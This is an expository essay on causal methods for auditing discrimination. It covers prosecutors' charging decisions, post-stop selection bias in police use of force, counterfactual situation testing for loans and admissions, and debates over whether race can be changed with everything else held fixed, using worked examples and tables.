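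### Prosecutors who see only the file

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) study that narrower kind of discrimination, in which a later decision-maker treats people differently after an earlier one has selected them. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the police file on each arrested person and decides whether to bring charges.

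The officer and the prosecutor each form their own impression of the person's race, and in principle someone could change one without the other. The arrest comes after the officer's impression but before the prosecutor's. For this example, let M = 1 for an arrest, Y = 1 for a charge, and R for the race the prosecutor perceives. The quantity of interest is

P(Y = 1 | do(R = 1), M = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(R = 0), M = 1)

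This is how much the charging rate among arrested people would change if someone altered only the race in the file. It is a direct effect on the prosecutor's decision, much like the effect of a name on a résumé.

Nobody altered the files, so Gaebler and colleagues estimate the effect from ordinary cases. They need a condition they call subset ignorability:

Y(r) ⊥ R | X, M = 1

Here Y(r) is the decision the prosecutor would make if the file gave the race as r, X is everything the auditor has recorded about the case, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Among arrested people with the same X, those whose files say "Black" and those whose files say "white" must be equally likely to be charged if all their files said "Black", and equally likely if all their files said "white". The auditor also needs overlap, meaning that each kind of case includes people of both races. She can then compare the charging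 rates of Black and white people within each kind of case and average the differences.

Discriminatory arrests don't necessarily violate this condition. Suppose a man's behaviour affects both his arrest and the officer's report, and the prosecutor knows about his behaviour only from the report. The path is

race → arrest ← behaviour → report → charge

Looking only at arrested people opens this path, but holding the report fixed closes it. For the same reason, selective records don't distort a flip test on a classifier. Gaebler and colleagues checked their method with simulated arrests and charges in which both officers and prosecutors discriminated. Their estimates were accurate when the auditor had the officer's report, but understated the prosecutors' discrimination when the auditor didn't.

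Measuring only the direct effect excludes some real harm. If an officer exaggerates in a report because the man they stopped is Black, and the prosecutor believes the report, the man faces charges because of discrimination, even though the direct effect of race on the prosecutor's decision is zero.

### Charging decisions in one county

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 in a large American county. In the analysis of race, prosecutors filed charges in 51% of the 14,686 cases involving Black people and 50% of the 11,232 involving white people. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offences, the place and time, and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.2. In a separate analysis of sex, the charging rate was 2.5 percentage points higher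 for men than for similar women.

The data left out some things that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably doesn't hold exactly. Gaebler and colleagues therefore calculated how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. A factor that predicted race and charges about as well as criminal history does wouldn't reverse the sign of the estimate for race, but one as informative as the alleged offences could, and in an extreme case the effect could exceed 13 points. They conclude that race had a limited effect on charging in this county. This is reasonable given how much the data covered, but it depends on prosecutors not relying heavily on something unrecorded.

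They also point out that a small direct effect doesn't make the system fair. In 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate. Black people still made up 62% of those charged, far more than their share of the county's residents.

### Does the condition need a coincidence?

Knox and colleagues replied to an early draft of this argument in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). They say that subset ignorability holds only when separate biases happen to add up to exactly zero.

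Their illustration uses jaywalking and assault. Officers stop minority people for either, but white people only for assault, so the two groups of stops differ in seriousness. Subset ignorability would require officers to be as likely to use force on a jaywalker as on someone committing assault. In the invented example with 1,000 encounters per group, the rates of force on Black people are 4% for jaywalking and 25% for assault, so the condition fails badly.

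If officers also stop some white people because they are white, the groups can match by luck. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a third of minority people's stops are for assault and two-thirds for jaywalking. Two-thirds of white people's stops are for assault, and the rest are stops that only white people face. Suppose that officers would use force on a minority person in every assault, 75% of jaywalking cases and 50% of the remaining kind. Then

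minority people's stops: 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 75% = 83.3%

white people's stops: 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 50% = 83.3%

The groups match, but if the figure for jaywalking were 70%, the first total would be 80% and the condition would fail. Knox and colleagues prove that if the encounters also differed between races before any stop, the bias from those differences would have to cancel the bias from selection exactly.

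The officer who decides whether to stop someone usually also decides whether to use force. The same sense of threat influences both decisions, but it goes unrecorded, so no auditor has a complete account of what the officer was thinking. This is a strong objection to using police stops to study force.

This objection is much weaker against the study of prosecutors. Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds without coincidence if one of three causal arrows is missing: race → stop, seriousness → stop, or seriousness → force. If a prosecutor wasn't at the scene, seriousness affects the decision only through the file. An auditor who has the whole file can block that path by controlling for its contents, so the condition holds because of how the decision is made.

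The published version of Gaebler and colleagues' paper is also more cautious than the draft. Knox and colleagues quote the draft as saying that its formal results were the same whether one person made both decisions or two people did. The published paper concedes that measuring discrimination in officers' use of force is challenging, because it is hard to imagine changing someone's race partway through an encounter. (It can happen: an officer might pull over a driver after a glimpse of their skin and then read a name on the licence that suggests a different race.)

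Knox and colleagues have shown that researchers can't determine how race affects police use of force from records of stops alone, and that the usual comparison probably misses much of the effect. This is compatible with Gaebler and colleagues' finding that an auditor can measure discrimination in a later decision even if an earlier one was biased, provided she has the information the later decision-maker used.

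### A ratio that needs less information

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* that researchers should measure something other than the average effect over stops, because that average can mislead even when calculated correctly. If officers stop some people for being white, and very few encounters involve minority people, the average can appear to favour minority people even though officers discriminate against them in both stops and the use of force.

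Zhao and colleagues propose the causal risk ratio, which covers all encounters:

causal risk ratio = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) / P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))

It is how many times as likely officers would be to use force if the person were Black as if the person were white. They show that it equals the ratio between the rates of force in stops, multiplied by a bias factor:

bias factor = odds that a stop involves a Black person / odds that an encounter does

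In the invented example, the ratio among stops is 8.2/20 = 0.41. The odds that a stop involves a Black person are 1,000 to 200, or 5, and the odds for encounters are 1,000 to 1,000, or 1. The causal risk ratio is therefore 0.41 × 5 = 2.05, which matches the ratio of the true rates, 8.2% to 4%.

The auditor needs to know only what share of encounters involved each group, not ρ or the total number of encounters. She doesn't have to assume that officers never stop anyone for being white, but she still has to assume that they record all force and meet people of both races in comparable circumstances.

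For New York, the ratio among stops was 1.29, meaning officers used force 29% more often on the Black people they stopped. With the bias factor, Zhao and colleagues got a ratio of 13.6 using the racial mix of encounters from a population survey of the New York metropolitan area, and 32.3 using the mix from a national survey about contact with the police.

The estimate is imprecise, since it more than doubles with the choice of survey. Neither survey counts the people New York officers saw. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black people make up a larger share of encounters than of residents, and the true ratio is smaller. Estimates for single precincts have the same problem, most obviously in Central Park, where the census recorded 25 residents and most people officers meet are visitors. Zhao and colleagues call their outside data crude approximations. Their results are good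 evidence that selection can hide a large disparity, but not that Black New Yorkers faced 13 or 32 times the risk.

### How did each case get into the file?

An auditor can't detect this problem from the file alone, so she has to ask how the file was created. She should find out whose decision put people in it and whether the protected attribute could have affected that decision. If it could, she should then ask whether anything unrecorded, such as an officer's sense of threat, influenced both that decision and the outcome she is studying. She also needs to know whether the complaint is about the later decision alone or the whole sequence, because a man whom officers stopped and handcuffed may object to the stop as well as the handcuffing.

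Analysts can introduce further selection by dropping stops from the data. When Knox and colleagues repeated Fryer's work on batons and pepper spray, they found that his procedure dropped every stop in which officers had used only milder force. That removed 99.8% of all uses of force from the analysis.

The best remedy is to count the people missing from the records. Knox and colleagues suggest doing this for traffic stops, using highway cameras that already record passing cars. Researchers could match number plates to police records to see which drivers officers stopped, searched or left alone. Mortgage records come closer to this because they include refusals, but they still omit people whom a lender discouraged from applying.

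## Whether a person's race can be changed with all else held fixed

An auditor can change the race in a prosecutor's file from Black to white and leave everything else the same. Critics doubt that this reveals the effect of race, because race may also have influenced the address, school and criminal record in the file. The edited file may then describe a white person whose history was partly shaped by racism against Black people.

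### Two possible comparators

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate the problem with the example of a university that grants tenure based only on how many papers a researcher has published. It turns down Clara and Mike, who each have 12 papers, so comparing them suggests that Clara's sex made no difference. But Clara is a mother, and parenthood tends to reduce mothers' output more than fathers'. If she would have published 18 papers as a man, the right person to compare her with may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure.

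Mike is the *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator, and Vincent is the *mutatis mutandis* comparator ("with the appropriate adjustments"). Flip tests, paired résumés and ordinary situation testing use a comparator like Mike. An auditor can find Mike in the university's records, but to find Vincent, the auditor must also estimate how many more papers Clara would have published if she hadn't become a mother. Álvarez and Ruggieri think auditors should consider Vincent, though they don't say he is always the better choice.

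### Building the adjusted comparator

Counterfactual situation testing, developed by Alvarez and Ruggieri, looks for comparators like Vincent. They try it first on 5,000 simulated loan applicants. The bank doesn't use sex, and it lends if

salary + 5 × balance > 225,000

Sex still affects who gets a loan, because in the simulation being a woman lowers both salary and balance. The penalties vary from woman to woman, but if we set them at their averages, with A = 1 for a woman, the equations are

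salary = U₁ − 15,000 × A

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂ − 1,200 × A

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's salary and balance.

The woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048 is a poor illustration here. Her total is 70,240 and her male counterpart's is 120,056, so this bank would refuse both. Suppose instead that a woman earns 85,000 and has 24,800 in her account. Her total is 209,000, and the bank refuses her. Three steps produce her male counterpart:

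1. Abduction infers her background facts from her record. U₁ is 85,000 + 15,000 = 100,000, and U₂ is 24,800 + 1,200 − 0.3 × 85,000 = 500.
2. Action sets A to 0 and keeps U₁ and U₂ as they are.
3. Prediction runs the equations again. His salary is 100,000, and his balance is 0.3 × 100,000 + 500 = 30,500.

His total is 252,500, so the bank would lend to him.

Counterfactual situation testing keeps the k women whom ordinary situation testing would use, but replaces the k men with those closest to her male counterpart. The score is the share of these women the bank refused, p_c, minus the share of these men it refused, p_t. A score above zero counts as possible discrimination. If the bank refused 12 of 15 women and 3 of 15 men, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Alvarez and Ruggieri also calculate a lower confidence limit,

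(p_c − p_t) − 1.645 × √([p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k)

which is about 0.36 here, so the difference is statistically significant.

This limit allows for chance differences among the neighbours but not for mistakes in the equations, which may matter more. For example, if being a woman lowered salaries by 3,000 instead of 15,000, the male counterpart's total would be 222,500, and the bank would refuse him too.

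### How many people each method flags

The simulated applicants include 1,712 women. The table shows how many of them each method flagged.

| Method | 15 neighbours of each sex | 250 neighbours of each sex |
|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 534 |
| The same, also counting the woman and her counterpart | 420 | 557 |
| Counterfactual fairness (her counterpart only) | 376 | 376 |

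A flip test would flag nobody, because the bank doesn't use sex. Situation testing flags 55 women because the female and male neighbours it compares aren't quite alike. In those cases, the women's average salary and balance give a total of 224,837, just below the cut-off, while the men's give 227,919, just above it. With 250 neighbours, the matches are looser and the test flags more women. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that as the number of neighbours grows to include everyone, the score becomes the raw difference between the groups.

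Alvarez and Ruggieri give approval rates of 13.5% for women and 40% for men, but these add up to the overall rate of 53.5%, so they must be shares of all applicants. The bank therefore approved about 39% of the women and 61% of the men. If it had also approved the 376 women, the women's rate would have matched the men's. Counterfactual fairness attributes the whole gap to sex, which is correct here because the simulation contains no other difference between men and women.

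With 15 neighbours, the version that counts the woman and her counterpart flags 44 women whom counterfactual fairness doesn't. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that in these cases the bank discriminates even though it is counterfactually fair. But their summary figures imply that all 44 women got their loans. The bank approved every man in these women's test groups, including their own counterparts, so counterfactual fairness would have flagged any of the women the bank refused. The test flags these women only because the bank refused some of the women most like them.

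Alvarez and Ruggieri also applied an invented admission rule, based on grades and test scores, to survey records of 21,790 applicants to American law schools. The rule doesn't use race or sex and admits about 2.3% of applicants. They flagged applicants using 15 neighbours.

| Method | Race | Sex | Race and sex, each tested separately | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 33 | 77 | 5 | 14 |
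| Counterfactual situation testing | 256 | 78 | 8 | 130 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 231 | 56 | 5 | 113 |

Adjusting the comparator makes a big difference for race and almost none for sex, presumably because sex has little effect on grades and scores in the equations used.

The last two columns concern non-white women. Separate testing counts a woman only if her race and her sex each produce a positive score, while combined testing compares non-white women with everyone else. Separate testing finds 8 women and combined testing finds 130, which supports legal scholars' worry that European law misses people by recognising only separate claims. However, race alone explains most of the extra cases. Among these women, the average refusal rate falls from 93% to 23% in the comparison with white counterparts, but only from 96% to 94% in the comparison with male counterparts. An ordinary race discrimination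 claim would probably have covered most of them.

### Three answers for one applicant

Counterfactual fairness requires the bank to make the same decision about the woman earning 85,000 and her male counterpart. The total effect also lets salary and balance change with sex but averages over all applicants, while the controlled direct effect holds her record fixed. The three measures can disagree. Suppose another bank tries to make up for women's lower pay by adding 20,000 to every woman's total.

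| | Bank that ignores sex | Bank that adds 20,000 for women |
|---|---|---|
| The woman with 85,000 and 24,800 | Refused | Approved |
| A man with the same salary and balance | Refused | Refused |
| Her male counterpart | Approved | Approved |
| Controlled direct effect of being a woman | 0 | +1 |
| Counterfactually fair to her? | No | Yes |
| Total effect on the approval rate | −21 points | −12 points |

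The total effects come from the same equations, with the penalties set to their averages. At the bank that adds 20,000, being a woman won her the loan if we hold her record fixed, and made no difference if we adjust it. On average, being a woman still lowers an applicant's chance of a loan there by 12 points. All three answers are correct, but they support different complaints. A man with the same salary and balance could object that the bank refused him because of his sex, and the direct effect would support him.

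Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their test for indirect discrimination under European law. They accept that the bank might persuade a court that it needs to consider income and balances, so a flag from their test can start a case but is not enough to establish discrimination.

### Why a race-only change may not exist

All three measures treat the protected attribute and salary as separate things. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject this for race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, recounts their example of a prosecutor who reads about an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. If someone changes the arrested man's race from Black to white, the address stays the same but means something different to the prosecutor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that the shared address makes the Black man "expected" and the white man "unexpected".

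Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection as an argument:

1. A person suffers direct race discrimination only if her race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is possible, at least in principle, to change it separately from the model's other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
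3. Race is socially constructed, so nobody could change it separately from the things that make it up.
4. Causal models therefore can't represent race discrimination.

Colour provides an analogy for the third step. Nobody can change a red object to blue while keeping it scarlet, because being scarlet is a way of being red. If living in certain places and attending certain schools are part of what it is to be Black in America, then for a similar reason nobody can change a person's race while keeping their address and schooling fixed.

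The objection depends on what race consists of. On a "thin" view, race is only a matter of appearance and ancestry, so income and address are effects of race, and a causal graph can include arrows from race to both. The objection requires a "thick" view, on which race also includes a person's social position. That view would also undermine counterfactual fairness and Alvarez and Ruggieri's test, since both use equations in which the protected attribute is a separate cause of other features. Alvarez and Ruggieri share Kohler-Hausmann's dissatisfaction with comparators like Mike, but complain that she offers no alternative to causal models.

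The thick view is easy to resist for addresses, since a Black woman who moves to a mostly white suburb doesn't become any less Black. Mossé and colleagues reply that no single feature has to be enough to change someone's race, and that even a move like this has racial meaning. Their example about gender is harder to dismiss. An investigator sends a man and a woman to job interviews with the same résumé, make-up and skirt. Everything but gender is equal, yet many people would say that the employer's reaction to a man in a skirt is a poor measure of how it treats men.

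*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) considers the claim that a woman called Nora would have got a loan if she hadn't been Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart say that an auditor testing this claim must state what being Latina consists of, whom the auditor consulted about it, which of Nora's other features stay the same, and why. They argue that existing methods seem to rely on an outdated idea of race as a biological trait. If races don't exist, a person's race can't be changed even in imagination, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that the usual social account of race allows the change either.

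They describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about Nora the same. That description fits a flip test better, since counterfactual fairness lets the things race affects change too. This mistake doesn't weaken their demand, because two auditors who change "Nora's race" and get different answers may have changed different things.

### Changing something narrower

One reply is to change the race that the decision-maker perceives a person to have, rather than the person's race itself. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011, and studies that vary the name on a résumé fit the idea. Mossé and colleagues object that perceived race raises the same problem, because people perceive race together with names, education and much else.

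An experiment that Leavitt reanalyses supports them. Hispanic adults heard a speech by an invented politician whom the researchers had described as either white or Latino. When the white politician spoke only English, 8% of listeners thought he was Hispanic. When he added two sentences in Spanish with a native accent, 35% did. The accent therefore changed the race people perceived, even though they had been told his race.

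Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, suggest splitting the attribute into parts that someone could change. Their examples are exam questions, including one about basketball that produced the largest gap between the sexes on the 1987 SAT, an American college entrance test. They think it makes little sense to ask how a girl would have answered as a boy, but an investigator can ask how she would have answered with a typical boy's exposure to sport. This makes the remedy obvious, since the examiners can replace the basketball question. But the approach works only if investigators can identify the part that matters, and nobody has a complete list of the parts of race.

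Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, hold the attribute fixed and ask what else would have to be different for the same person to get a better outcome. In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but hires minority applicants only if they are qualified, so a rejected minority applicant would need qualifications that majority applicants don't need.

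For the invented bank that subtracts 4,000 from women's totals and lends at 40,000, this method would show that a woman with a total of 42,048 needs another 1,952 to get a loan. That advice is useful and doesn't involve changing her sex. To show that the bank discriminates, though, an auditor must also point out that a man with her salary and balance needs nothing more, so the auditor still has to choose a comparator.

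The simplest reply is that an auditor can change the entry in the race field, though this applies only to records and software. She can do this without a theory of race, just as she can change the salary field without a theory of money. Leavitt's account, which treats race as what the file records, comes closest to this reply. On that account, a file that combines one race with a history more typical of another is unusual but well defined.

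The program may well treat the same address differently when the race entry changes, much as the prosecutor does. The flip test captures this because f(1, x) − f(0, x) includes everything the program does differently when the entry changes. The test fully answers whether the program would have approved an applicant with a different race entry, but it doesn't show how her life would have gone if she had been white.

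### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the thick view of race and causal models by using two models at different levels of detail. They compare race with colour as it affects a bird that pecks at anything red. The detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet and cyan, and the simpler model contains only red and blue. A rule they call an alignment assigns each shade to a colour.

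We can turn a crimson object cyan and see whether the bird pecks, or change "red" to "blue" in the simpler model and read off the result. If the two results always agree, the alignment is causally consistent and the simpler model is a good summary. Colour and shade never appear in the same model, so we never have to change one without changing the other.

For race, the detailed model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history, and the alignment assigns each combination of them to a race. Changing a person's race then means changing enough of these features that the alignment assigns the person to a different race. This removes the logical obstacle raised by the objection, because modularity has to hold only within each model.

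Race may not have a single effect. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé can change which race is most common among people with that résumé, and so can changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Suppose that changing the name lowers the chance of an interview by 3 points and changing the university lowers it by 10. The effect of race is then 3 points, 10 points or some average, depending on which features the auditor changes and how much weight she gives each. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is partly a moral judgement about what counts as discrimination. Their framework leaves that judgement to auditors but requires them to write it down, as Kasirzadeh and Smart want.

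### Letting other features vary with race

Leavitt rejects an assumption that both sides have tended to share, which is that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. In Leavitt's approach, the thing that changes is the file or person the decision-maker encounters, so nobody's own race has to change. An employer could receive a file about a Black applicant or a file about a white applicant, and the two files may differ in other ways as well. Let ȳ(a, v) be the average response to a file with race a and other features v. The all-else-equal effect is

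Σ_v [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v)

where the weights ρ(v) are the same for both races. The within-race effect gives each race its own weights, q₁(v) and q₀(v), based on how common each feature is in that group:

Σ_v ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ_v ȳ(0, v) q₀(v)

The experiment with the invented politician shows how much the choice can matter. These are listeners' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, when he included some Spanish.

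| | American accent in Spanish | Native accent in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| White politician | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic politician | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Within each column race makes almost no difference, so the all-else-equal effect is −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the within-race effect, Leavitt took the weights from real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish. Among them, 96% of the white candidates had an American accent and 83% of the Hispanic candidates had a native one. The effect is

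(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) = 0.10

with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do favour Hispanic candidates, provided we count speaking native Spanish as part of being a Hispanic candidate.

The same random assignment supports both estimates, so researchers can't defend the all-else-equal effect as the only one a sound experiment can measure. But the table shows that the accent produces the whole 0.10, since listeners preferred a native accent just as much when the politician was white. Someone who calls this an effect of race should also say that it would disappear if white candidates learned to speak Spanish like native speakers.

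For software, the within-race effect turns out to be familiar. If the weights are the actual shares of applicants with each set of features, the formula gives one group's approval rate minus the other's. Take the 200 invented loan applicants, and suppose the bank approves 80% of people in the high salary band and 30% in the low band, whatever their sex. The all-else-equal effect of being a woman is zero. Only 20% of the women are in the high band, compared with 60% of the men, so the within-group effect is

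(0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%) − (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%) = −20 points

This is the raw gap in approval rates. Leavitt can justifiably call it causal because it describes how the bank would respond to a different mix of files. But a bank that considers only salary could have the same gap as one that penalises women.

### Which features should a comparator share?

The constructivist objection matters most when an auditor decides which features to hold fixed. The 2020 Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County* shows that this choice can determine the result even when the rule is clear. An employer fired a man for being gay. As Mossé and colleagues explain, the majority held that this was sex discrimination because the employer would have kept a woman who was attracted to men. The dissenting judges replied that the employer would have fired a woman who was attracted to women.

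Suppose a company uses software that fires every gay employee. The company could record an employee's orientation in either of two ways, and a flip test of sex would give a different result for each.

| | File records "attracted to men" | File records "gay" |
|---|---|---|
| The employee as he is | Man, yes: fired | Man, yes: fired |
| With only the sex entry changed | Woman, yes: kept | Woman, yes: fired |
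| Direct effect of sex | Found | Not found |

The software fires the same people whichever fact about the man the company records. An auditor can get an exact answer from the flip test in either case, but the answer depends on which fact was recorded. Sex is part of the definition of "gay", for example, so changing a person's sex while holding that entry fixed also changes whom the person is attracted to. The auditor therefore has to find out what each entry means, and whether its meaning already includes the protected attribute, before she treats a result of zero as reassuring.

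A person's sex may affect their salary but isn't part of the definition of salary. Whether to hold salary fixed depends on the complaint. A woman who says the bank marked her down for being a woman should be compared with a man who earns the same salary. If she says it is unfair to judge women by salaries that discrimination has lowered, that comparison leaves out the effect she objects to. She then needs a comparator with an adjusted salary, and evidence for the size of the adjustment.

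An auditor can also hold some features fixed and let others vary. Leavitt gives an example from research on medical care. An influential Institute of Medicine report treated differences in care as acceptable if they reflected patients' needs or preferences. When later researchers compared Black and white patients, they held health fixed because they thought a doctor should consider it, but let income vary because they thought a doctor shouldn't. A lender's auditor might reverse those choices, since income helps show whether someone can repay.

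The choice of comparator also affects the remedy. If the university had given Mike tenure with 12 papers, Clara could ask it to reverse its decision about her. Comparing her with Vincent instead supports changing the rule, for example by allowing for time spent on childcare when counting papers.
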